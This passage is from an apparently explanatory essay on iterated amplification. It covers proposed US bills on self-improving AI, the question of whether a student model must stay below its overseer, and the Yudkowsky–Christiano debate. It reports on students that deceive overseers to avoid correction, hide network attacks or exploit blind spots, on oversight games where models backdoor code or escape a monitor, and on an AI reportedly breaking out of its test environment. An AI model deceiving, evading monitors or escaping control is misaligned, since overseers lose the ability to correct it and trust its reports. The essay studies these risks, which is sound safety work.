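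The draft does not settle whether amplification and distillation both count as training. Amplification generates text, which does not optimise any model's parameters. But the draft lists reinforcement learning as training, and in reinforcement learning a model alternates between writing answers and learning from them. It would be strange to count only half of that process.

A compute limit affects the two versions of the method differently. By the same rule of thumb, 10²² FLOP is enough to train a student with 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens. If H's answers averaged 500 tokens, that would be 33 million answers. At 15 minutes each, they would take more than 4,000 people a year of full-time work. Training on each answer ten times would cut this to about 400 people, which is still a lot for one round. A developer who kept a person in every example would therefore usually stay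 below the reporting line, where the draft imposes no requirements. The learned predictor makes rounds of 5 × 10²² FLOP practical. The draft's thresholds would favour human involvement in practice, although the draft never mentions it.

### A ban on models that improve themselves

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a more direct ban in September 2026, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that recursively self-improve until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, according to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. The ban would also cover models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. Khanna had not yet introduced the bill, and Stan's account relies on a summary he gave CNBC, so the bill's wording may differ. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction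 Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026), published later the same day, described the measure as a temporary ban on "recursive AI".

Whether a ban would forbid iterated amplification depends largely on how the final text defines recursive self-improvement. Under Conitzer's definition, an AI system itself designs and creates its successor. That would mostly exclude iterated amplification, because the copies of A answer questions about costs or solubility, and people design the student. Even H′ only imitates how a person splits up a question.

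*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive improvement much more widely, as a process in which the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. The process can include people, automated evaluators and many AI agents, and it need not involve a program that rewrites its own code. Christiano's loop fits this definition because each student becomes a better helper for training the next. Both versions therefore count from the first round that produces a real gain.

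The same work defines a narrower category, autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the generating, evaluating and implementing of improvements, with limited human direction. This is probably closest to what worries Khanna, and it separates the two versions of the method fairly well. In the version with a person in every round, H writes the lessons while engineers test the student and run the training. In the version with H′, AI generates all the lessons. If the student also learns by reward, AI evaluates its answers too, and people only start the training program and look at the results. The definition doesn't specify when human direction becomes "limited", so a statute that used it would have to list which tasks a person must keep.

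Khanna's clause about models that change their own objectives could also cover the continuous version trained by reward, where the model helps to set its own scores. A lawyer could argue that the model isn't changing its objectives on its own as long as H gives the final score. If H′ and a model of H's scores do all of H's work, that argument mostly fails.

Under Khanna's plan, a large company using iterated amplification would have to deal with a new federal agency even if the ban did not cover the method. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory.

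### A ban on the finished system

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would regulate the resulting AI system, whether a person, a program or another model trained it. Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the two unveiled it on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described them as drawing a line on "one type of AI".

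Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes a superintelligent system as one that "exceeds human cognitive ability" and doesn't mention matching it.

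The two descriptions differ greatly in how they affect iterated amplification. With perfect distillation, A₀ answers every question it was trained on as H would. If that range of questions is broad, A₀ is already illegal under the sponsors' wording, even though no AI has yet trained another. If the ban covers only systems that exceed human ability, A₀ is lawful and the first illegal system is A₁, which answers as well as H could after 11 consultations. Distillation is imperfect in practice, so the system might not cross that threshold until several rounds later, and nobody could predict which round it would be.

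It is also unclear which humans the sponsors mean. A model might match an average adult on most written tasks long before it matches a specialist on any of them.

The wording about easy modification also leaves unclear what counts as modifying a system. If arranging several copies around a person counts, an official would have to judge A₀ by what ten copies, or a thousand, can do together. If only changes to the weights count, the official could judge the single model, but would have to ask how easily one more round of distillation would turn it into a system the ban forbids.

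A developer could be punished before any student reached human level, because the penalties would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. A prosecutor could quote Christiano's aim of training models on tasks beyond any single person's ability as evidence of an attempt. A developer who planned to stop after two or three rounds, with a model for some narrow purpose, would have a stronger defense. If a student did reach human level, the new agency would supervise its destruction.

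Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced AI development until the agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Their summary does not define "advanced". If the word covers the leading companies' current models, the pause would stop nearly all training at those companies, including both versions of iterated amplification, regardless of what the student models could do.

Cappelletti reported that the bill faced long odds in a Congress under Republican control, although some employees of AI companies had endorsed it.

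### Watching without forbidding

In 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which responds to worries about self-improving AI but bans nothing. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, quotes him warning of what may follow when people "let machines train machines". The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to track how far AI systems develop their own successors. Federal tests before a model's release would also have to measure its ability to do AI research autonomously.

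Under the bill, federal evaluators could also ask developers for their internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work goes ahead without human review. These estimates would be useful for iterated amplification because they could distinguish laboratories that describe their method in the same words. A laboratory with a person involved in every example could report a figure close to zero for its training data. A laboratory that relied on H′ might have people check a thousand transcripts out of ten million, and would have to report that 99.99% had no human review. Under ControlAI's rule, both laboratories would be breaking the law.

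The press release presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development. It also mentions that an AI system broke out of its test environment the month before and compromised another organisation's systems, and that no federal agency had advance visibility.

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

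### Verdicts on the two versions

The table assumes that the loop works and that each student is more capable than the last. The text of a bill could change any verdict based only on a summary or press account.

| Proposal | Wording that decides it | A person in every round | A learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI's plan) | "No AIs improving AIs", limited to found systems | Very likely forbidden from the first round | Forbidden from the first round |
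| IDAIS red line (scientists' statement) | No self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Allowed | Allowed if people approve each new student; doubtful if rounds run automatically |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (draft) | Limits of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run and 10²³ per post-training run | Allowed, usually without reporting; limits on research may apply | Allowed with reporting if each run stays within the limits; one continuous run may exceed them |
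| Human Control Over AI Act (press account of a summary) | Models that "recursively self-improve" | Unclear; forbidden only under a wide definition | Probably forbidden until an agency approves it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (sponsors' summary) | AI that can "match or exceed" human performance | Forbidden once a student reaches human level, possibly at A₀; the pause may apply earlier | The same |
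| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (press release) | Tracking and testing of AI that develops AI | Allowed | Allowed; evaluators may ask how much work had no human review |

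## Whether its safety depends on the student staying below its teacher

Most of these bans treat rising capability as the danger, and iterated amplification is designed to raise it. A defender of the method can reply that in Christiano's loop, each new model learns from an amplified system that is more capable than the model and can check its work. In Good's scenario, by contrast, a machine builds a successor that surpasses it, and nothing stronger than the successor exists to check the work. Anyone who wants to exempt the method has to show how much of its safety depends on this difference, and whether real training preserves it.

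### Three premises

The safety argument has the form of a proof by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. It needs three premises:

1. The first model, A₀, is aligned.
2. If a model is aligned, so is the amplified system that H forms with copies of it.
3. If an amplified system is aligned, so is the student it trains.

By the first premise, A₀ is aligned. By the second, so is H with ten copies of A₀, and by the third, so is A₁. The same argument then applies to A₁, so if the premises hold in every round, every later model is also aligned.

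Cotra's 2018 summary of the method gives reasons for the first two premises. A₀ has learned to do a job as H would do it. In the amplified system, each copy still makes only the kind of decision that a human assistant would make, and H decides how to use the results. The third premise is harder to support because distillation is the only step that changes weights, so it could introduce a new and unwanted goal.

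Cotra based her defence of that premise on the training technique, hoping that imitation and similarly narrow methods would add nothing new. Christiano relied more on the overseer. In an essay on designing rewards, he assumed an overseer that is smarter than the student and makes good decisions, then asked how to turn its judgements into a training signal. The human trainer in his 2018 interview starts with the same advantage. Other people have summarised the idea more bluntly, saying that the new model should be smarter than the last one but less smart than the amplified system, and therefore unable to fool that system.

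The ceiling condition is that the student is no more capable than the amplified system that trains it. This is only part of the third premise. The overseer must also notice when the student does something bad, and training must then remove the behaviour rather than teach the student to hide it.

### A limit on each step but not on the total

In a simple model, capability can grow from round to round even if each student stays below its teacher. Suppose capability lies on a single scale, amplification multiplies it by g, and distillation keeps a fraction r of the result. A model of capability c then becomes part of an amplified system of capability gc, which trains a student of capability rgc. Capability grows each round when rg is greater than 1. The overseer has capability gc, which is 1/r times the new student's, so it stays ahead when r is below 1.

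With g = 1.5 and r = 0.9, five rounds look like this:

| Round | Current model | Amplified system | New student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.03 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 2.73 | 2.46 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 3.69 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 3.32 | 4.98 | 4.48 |

The amplified system is always 1.11 times as capable as the student it trains, but the fifth student is still about 4.5 times as capable as the first model, and a tenth would be about 20 times as capable. The ceiling condition therefore doesn't help a legislator who wants to keep AI below some absolute level.

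It also doesn't enable H to judge the fifth student. H is still at about 1 on this scale, since A₀ only imitates H. Most of the overseer's 4.98 comes from copies of the fourth student, so anyone who trusts the overseer in round five is relying on all four earlier rounds having gone well.

Capability grows while the overseer keeps its edge only if r is between 1/g and 1, which here means between 0.67 and 1. At 0.6, each round loses more capability than it gains. At 1.1, the student comes out 10% above its overseer, and five rounds multiply capability by about 12 instead of 4.5. A developer who looked only at benchmark scores would therefore see breaking the condition as an improvement. The earlier figure of 1,111 consultations assumed perfect distillation, which corresponds to r = 1 and leaves the overseer no more capable than the student.

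In practice g would not stay at 1.5, because extra copies should help less as the loop approaches HCH. Growth stops when g falls to 1/r. Measuring ability on a single scale is a more serious simplification, because a student can be weaker than its overseer at almost everything and still be better at the one thing that matters, such as making a harmful change to a router look routine.

### Students that outgrow the answers they copy

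A reader of Cotra's summary concluded that the imitation version was safe, because each student in effect imitates a larger group of people, but that the version with reward was not. Imitation targets the teacher's level, so r should often be slightly below 1.

It can also be above 1. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger notes that the overseer is always at least as strong as the systems the student learned to imitate, but that the student may become stronger than those systems if it compresses what they do. Suppose A₁ learns from 10,000 answers about construction costs, some of which contain careless slips by H and the copies. A general method for estimating costs takes up much less room in the weights than 10,000 separate answers, and a student that has learned the method won't reproduce every slip. Hubinger thinks a developer needs this kind of compression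 to make the training affordable, so forbidding it isn't an option.

The best-known demonstration came from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people have to supervise models much more capable than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. To find out how well the large model could do with perfect supervision, they trained another copy of it on the correct answers.

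Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the same model as the student scores 90% when trained on correct answers, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% of the gap when an added training term encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted its teacher's labels.

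Burns and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, the large model's general training on text, which had already given it most of the knowledge it needed. The weak labels only had to show it which task to perform. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) support this explanation with a proof that a student can surpass its supervisor if pretraining has brought it close enough to a good solution. They build on earlier results showing that learning fails from random weights. In their analysis, the student improves at first and then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias.

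In their 2018 experiments on iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues started from random weights, so their student had no hidden knowledge for the teacher's answers to draw out. A developer today would almost certainly start from a pretrained language model, and might well use a larger one in each round. The assumption that the student stays below its teacher was therefore much safer in the original experiments than it would be now.

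More recent students have gone further past their teachers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters that could solve 6.9% of a set of chess puzzles. A student with 14 billion parameters, which solved none of the puzzles before training, solved 38.1% after learning from the teacher's answers. Filtering those answers to keep only the ones most likely to be right raised the student's score to 44.1%.

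They also built a chain in which each student taught a larger one, much as in Christiano's loop but without amplification. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 40.1% and taught the 14-billion-parameter model, which reached 48.2%. Training the largest model on the correct answers gave only 40.0%. If we used these scores as the capability scale, g would be 1 and r would be about 1.2 in the last step, so all the growth came from students surpassing their teachers. The filter had learned from puzzles with known answers, and nobody would have such answers for a question like how to defend a large network, but the student that went from zero to 38.1% was trained without a filter.

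A student doesn't need to be larger than its teacher. Using the same teacher, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a student of equal size on unfiltered answers, and it solved 10.6% of the puzzles. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines how this can happen in a simple statistical model where teacher and student choose from the same set of possible solutions. The student sees too few of the teacher's labels to reproduce the teacher exactly, and some of the teacher's errors may be among what it fails to copy.

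None of this shows that surpassing a teacher is dangerous. A student that solves more chess puzzles than its teacher is the intended result, and Burns and colleagues took their results as a hopeful sign that weak supervisors could guide strong models. On that view, the ceiling condition may be unnecessary, because a capable model might learn what its supervisor intends from flawed examples. But students recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the closest of the tasks to judging good behaviour. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's, because they will have learned a great deal about human errors. Testing whether a student's answers are correct also can't show whether it is concealing anything.

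### Reward has no ceiling of its own

A student that learns from rewards can keep improving as long as the overseer can tell a better answer from a worse one, even when the overseer couldn't have written either.

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of training in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*. They warn that ordinary distillation makes a weak teacher the target and so may impose its limits on the student. Their student instead learns from a verifier, a program that checks whether answers are correct, and the weak teacher influences only the size of each learning step. The step is larger when the verifier's signal points in the same direction as the teacher's own earlier improvement. The students learned faster and surpassed their teachers, and their writing stayed closer to that of models trained with the verifier alone. Christiano's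 hard tasks have no such verifier, so the training signal there has to come entirely from the overseer's judgement.

In an online discussion, someone asked Christiano what reward adds to imitation if the amplified system can already demonstrate the work at the level you want. Part of his answer was competition with developers who train by reward. He also gave the example of building a tower of blocks. An expert stacks the blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99 times in 100. A clumsy student that copies the expert's speed knocks the tower down every time. The student should stack slowly, but it can't learn this by imitation because the expert never does it. Reward would let the student discover the slower method.

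A large edge therefore makes imitation harder. If the amplified system is far beyond what the student's model can represent, copying it may give poor results and lower r. But a larger edge is better for an overseer that has to catch the student's mistakes.

The overseer can impose a ceiling on the student by being strict. H could approve only actions whose good consequences H and the copies can foresee, and give a low score to anything they don't understand. A student that surpasses the overseer then gains nothing from it, at least in that round, and later rounds can raise the standard. Christiano objected that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to find. A strict overseer would never approve them, and by the time amplification had made the reasons clear, a more capable student would have found new actions whose reasons were even harder to find. The strict rule therefore reduces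 capability in every round, which puts anyone who follows it at a disadvantage to a competitor who ignores it.

The lenient alternative is to score results, such as whether an attack on the network seems to have happened. That removes the ceiling but brings back the problem of suppressed alarms, because a student can also score well by hiding attacks from H.

### One model that trains continuously

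When engineers train a single model continuously, the relevant overseer is H working with copies of the current model. An inspector could easily compare the model with its starting version by mistake, but any successful training would make the finished model far more capable than that version.

In the simple model above, that overseer has an edge of g over the current student. Christiano and colleagues used averaged weights for the copies, which makes the edge slightly smaller. If g is 1.5 and the student improves by 2% over the averaging period, the edge falls to about 1.47. The student would have to improve by more than 50% within one averaging period to overtake its overseer.

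Whether that could happen depends on how smoothly models improve. In another online exchange, one researcher was comfortable assuming that training is slow and continuous, so that an amplified earlier model can always oversee the current one. The other wasn't sure, because people sometimes see where a series of small improvements is heading and jump straight to the end, and a future training algorithm might do the same. METR's evidence about Anthropic concerns progress over months and doesn't settle what can happen within a single training run.

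Another weakness of the continuous version is that its overseer consists mostly of copies of the student, and a larger g doesn't fix this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about using AI agents for safety research, warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' errors more alike than people's. Ten copies can divide up a question and spend longer on it than the student did, so they should catch its careless mistakes, but they will share anything false it has learned about routers.

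### Looking inside the student

Perhaps an overseer that could see how the student arrived at an answer wouldn't need to be more capable than the student. Christiano called the problem of giving the overseer enough of this information "informed oversight", and his usual example was plagiarism. A student asked for an original picture instead copies an existing one with a few changes. Even a much smarter overseer may give the copy full marks, because the student only had to look at one picture, while an overseer who sees only the result would have to compare it with every picture in existence.

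Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. A strong agent B scores the actions of a weak agent A, and U is how good an action really is. If B's score is the best available estimate of U, even given everything A knows, then A gets the highest score by choosing the action that is truly best. But A knows things about its own action that B doesn't, such as where the picture came from. A can therefore predict where the score will be too high, even though B is more intelligent.

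Students can learn things during training that the overseer doesn't know. A student that defends networks might come to rely on a traffic pattern that no copy has ever put into words, while the overseer approaches each case afresh. Christiano saw no obvious guarantee that the overseer's reasoning would cover everything a student had learned this way. He wanted the overseer to be more capable in the stronger sense of knowing everything the student knows.

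He later developed this idea under the name universality. Roughly, an overseer is universal with respect to a student if someone who heard what both believed would always side with the overseer. If the overseer is universal, the argument for safe rewards works. Suppose the student chooses one change to the firewall over another because it expects a higher score. The score is the overseer's estimate of how good each change is, and the overseer's beliefs are better than the student's on every point, so the student has chosen the better change as far as anyone can tell. The argument fails if the student knows even one relevant fact that the overseer doesn't.

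This requirement is stricter than the ceiling condition in one way, because being smarter overall isn't enough for an overseer to meet it. It is also less strict in another way, because an overseer with good access to the student's internals might need to be only slightly more capable than the student, or perhaps no more capable. Christiano's practical version lets the overseer examine the student's computation as a hint, and following a line of thought is usually easier than coming up with it. For example, a person with no artistic talent could recognise a copied picture if someone pointed to the original.

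Even with access to the weights, the overseer has to translate a long list of numbers into something H can understand. Researchers have had some success with narrow questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter was a small network that used the chess teacher's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, to predict whether each answer was right. The teacher was wrong on more than 90% of the puzzles, yet about 95% of the answers the filter kept were correct. The filter worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It was also detecting unintentional mistakes in a small model that had no incentive to hide them.

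Hubinger suggests that an overseer could check for something narrower than deception, namely whether the student is myopic. A myopic student chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, and ignores the answer's later effects, so it wouldn't mislead the overseer to gain something later. If myopia is easier to verify than the absence of deception, the overseer would need less of an advantage over the student. For now, access to the student's internals looks more like a way for a more capable overseer to use its advantage than a substitute for that advantage.

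### What happens when the overseer is weaker

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when the ceiling condition fails. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a usually stronger model, called Houdini, that tries to get past it. Language models of different strengths played both roles in four games. In Mafia, five villagers have to work out which player is secretly a killer. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge has to pick the true one. In Backdoor Code, a model hides a fault in a working program and a reviewer has to notice it. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, and a third model narrates the outcome.

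The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. The weaker player's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the difference in rating, so a player 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven. Each model got separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. The researchers measured its general capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted lines relating skill in each game to general capability and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points above its overseer in general capability.

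| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success fell further as the target became stronger.

General capability helped more in some games than in others. In Debate and Wargames, stronger Houdinis did hardly any better than weak ones, while stronger Guards did improve. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more than Guards, but mainly because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor. Stronger models were no better at hiding a backdoor that worked. Engels and colleagues also expect skill to level off in some tasks, as it does in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw however intelligent they are. In such a task, a student could surpass its overseer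 in general capability without any loss of safety.

The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted and checks the next, and every check must succeed. Suppose the final target is 500 points above the first overseer in general capability and 300 points above it in the game, and that skill rises one for one with capability on both sides. By the researchers' formula, direct oversight succeeds about 15% of the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps has about a 43% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is about 18%. Adding a second model in between lowers the chance that every step succeeds to about 16%, because the easier steps no longer make up for the extra chance of failure.

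Engels and colleagues list iterated amplification among the methods that let weaker systems oversee stronger ones. H alone is soon weaker than the student, but Christiano meant the amplified system to be stronger than the student in each round. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which cites the Engels study for how success depends on the capability gap, more accurately describes the method as splitting a hard evaluation into parts that people can supervise. So the percentages in the table are estimates for a developer whose students are no longer weaker than their amplified teachers, not for the method working as planned.

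If the Guard instead leads by 400 points in the game itself, the same formula predicts that it will win ten times in eleven. That is far better than 9.4%, but the student would still get past the overseer once in eleven attempts. If five rounds each depended on one such contest, the overseer would win all five about 62% of the time.

These numbers are rough. The Houdinis had instructions to deceive but no training in it, and the backdoors were simple enough that people could often spot them. The researchers tested only single contests and calculated the results for chains by assuming that each step was independent. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.0% estimate from the fitted lines. There is also no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight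 protocols in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

### Which versions need the condition

The basic safety case for imitation doesn't require the student to be less capable than its teacher. If the student only reproduces the answers of a trusted system, it is safe because of what it copies, and nobody has to outsmart it. The condition becomes necessary when developers stop relying on the copy being faithful. In Hubinger's version of imitation, the amplified system inspects the student for deception whenever the training target changes, and that inspection is much less reliable if the student is more capable than the system inspecting it. The condition matters more when the student is pretrained, since the weak-to-strong experiments show that such a model brings abilities its teacher never demonstrated.

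Training by reward depends from the start on the student staying below its teacher, in Christiano's stronger sense. Only the score separates good behaviour from bad, so the overseer has to know whatever the student knows that bears on the answer. Scoring visible results does not ensure this. Having the overseer approve only what it can foresee comes close to ensuring it, but reduces capability.

Continuous training has the same requirements as the chosen signal, with the current amplified system as the point of comparison. With separate generations, engineers could try to measure r directly by giving the student and its overseer the same questions, although no one would have an answer key for the hardest ones.

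No version is safe merely because the student stays below its teacher. The condition compares only abilities, and a more capable overseer can still lack the one fact it needs, as with the copied picture. It can also miss a weaker student's faults if hiding a fault is easier than finding one. Hubinger says whether that is so will depend heavily on the tools for looking inside models. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that training pressure tends to leave behind the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch, so a student can learn to exploit an overseer's blind spots without planning to. The third premise also assumes that the overseer is aligned. If an earlier round has gone wrong, a more capable teacher will only pass on the fault more reliably.

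## Whether alignment survives repeated rounds

A round can turn an aligned model into a misaligned one even if every amplified system is more capable than the student it trains. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, doubted that either amplification or distillation would preserve alignment. Christiano replied point by point, agreeing that the difficulties were real but saying he thought research could overcome them. Yudkowsky suspected the method could work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence.

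That spring Christiano also offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, listed several ways the approach might fail, including that some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person but impossible to split safely into smaller parts.

### Work that may not split

In Yudkowsky's test case, as in Christiano's relativity textbook example, each worker has one day. The workers start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based technique for training neural networks. An untrained person can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. He couldn't see how any number of these workers would invent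 it, unless they were mechanically following a program that none of them understood.

Christiano thought amplification could do things that seemed even harder, and wanted to settle the matter by experiment. A commenter suggested that the answer depends on how long each worker has. If scientists work for a week each, a newcomer might spend a day or two learning what the others have found and still have time to contribute. But ten million scientists with ten minutes each probably couldn't replace one scientist with a week, because nobody would have time to catch up. The 15-minute consultations in the earlier example, which used 1,111 of them, would be uncomfortably close to the ten-minute case.

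Christiano's answer was to split up the knowledge as well as the work. Different people could each keep track of one condition that a theory has to satisfy, without anyone holding the whole theory in their head. He argued that people can divide up anything they can write down formally, and that intuition mostly helps them reach the same conclusions faster than formal steps would.

Some skills are harder to divide into small tasks. A translator's skill comes from years of practice, and the translator can't explain most of it. If H gives the translator one word at a time, most of that skill goes unused. Christiano granted this, but said the amplified system needn't get the skill from a person. It could learn the language from data, as long as the tree of people has a good enough general method for doing so. He thought the real question was whether the tree has such a method, which is still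 a question about what HCH can do.

Sudden insight poses a similar problem, since people can't say where their ideas come from. Christiano proposes replacing it with a search through many candidate solutions, checking each one. There are about a billion strings of 30 binary digits to check, and each extra digit doubles the number. The loop would avoid an exhaustive search by starting with short problems. A student would learn which branches are worth exploring, and the next amplified system would use that knowledge to search deeper, as AlphaGo Zero does. A commenter objected that a student may solve short problems with a shortcut it can't describe, so H would have no way to apply the shortcut to longer ones.

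A wide search is also dangerous, because it may turn up a bad solution that fools whoever is checking. Christiano's reply therefore depends on people being able to divide up the work of checking a solution, even when they can't divide up the insight needed to find it. He guessed in 2018 that good demonstrations of people splitting up hard problems would arrive within a year or two, and admitted two years later that progress had been much slower than he had hoped.

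### Good workers and a bad result

If Yudkowsky's workers did invent something, they might not know what it was for. He compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, who speaks no Chinese but follows written rules for handling symbols, so that the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. Yudkowsky pointed out that the man couldn't use the room to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know which symbols are about food. Similarly, the workers' good intentions can't influence a plan that none of them understands.

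Christiano replied that he had never assumed that good parts make a good whole. He thought misalignment comes from "specific optimization pressures", meaning some process that searches hard for whatever scores well on the wrong measure. He wanted to begin with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. He agreed that the workers could create one by accident. For example, their combined steps might amount to a search for whatever they would approve of most, which Yudkowsky expected would find ways of manipulating them. Christiano had no proof that useful work could avoid this, and again hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

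A commenter was reassured by the fact that most large companies misbehave only moderately, even though no employee understands everything they do. The commenter's explanation was that executives have a rough picture of the whole, as H does at the top of the tree. However, executives also learn from sales and complaints, while H may have only the answers passed up from lower in the tree.

Yudkowsky also raised the problem that amplification, unlike AlphaGo Zero, has no outside result to correct it, so it can improve only as far as its own judgement allows. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than a person who thinks for as long as they like. He thought that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had little time.

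The largest prize, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for arguments about corrigibility, meaning here that a model helps users and keeps them in control. Christiano wanted the first model to learn corrigibility from H and every later model to keep it. Wei Dai doubted that a model could learn it from small pieces of a task. Someone who sees only a question about the price of railway track has little chance to show how they would treat a user who wanted to change the whole plan.

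### Students that copy for the wrong reasons

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* distinguishes outer alignment, which is whether a model that pursued its training target would be safe, from inner alignment, which is whether the model actually pursues that target. In the imitation version of Christiano's method, outer alignment depends on whether HCH is trustworthy, but inner alignment can fail even if it is.

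Suppose one student tries to answer as H would. Another has a different goal, but has worked out that answering as H would is the best way to avoid correction until it has more freedom. Both give the same answers to the training questions, so the training program adjusts them in the same way. Engineers might then use the second, deceptive student to help train the next one.

Yudkowsky's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people ended up with hundreds of goals, and none of them is to pass on as many genes as possible. Christiano replied that no one was guiding evolution to prevent this, whereas developers can train a model on situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour, and can include situations where the model seems to be unobserved. He also thought that docility is an easier target than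 a precise goal, and that people might well be able to breed docile superhumans with existing methods.

One thing Yudkowsky liked about imitation was that a student that copied a trustworthy person exactly would have that person's properties and no others, so inner alignment would stop being a problem. Training by reward offers no such guarantee. A test can confirm that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but it can't rule out that the program also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals.

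But he thought exact imitation was out of reach because it is harder than outperforming the original. A program that played Go so much like the Japanese master Shusaku that scholars couldn't tell them apart would need more ability than one that merely beat him. A student that could imitate people exactly would therefore already be powerful enough to be dangerous. Inexact imitation might be safe if its only effect were to make the student slightly less intelligent. But if we know only that people can't tell the copy from the original, the copy could still have any fault that people can't detect.

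Christiano agreed, and said he wasn't relying on exact imitation. He was relying on a more capable overseer being able to see why the student acted as it did (informed oversight), and on training methods that rule out disastrous behaviour even in rare situations. He said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

Hubinger says the amplified system must inspect the student often enough to catch deception as it begins, because a deceptive student may start hiding the evidence. In another of his designs, training also directly pushes the student to lower the amplified system's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which the student could do by concealing the danger.

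Experience with current models supports some of this worry. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic group that studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a serious problem for a method in which the questions get harder every round, because a student may learn to be honest about transport costs without being honest about network security.

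Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an overseer that reads the reasoning will miss more. None of this means that current models are secretly hostile. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) thinks most of them are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

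### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

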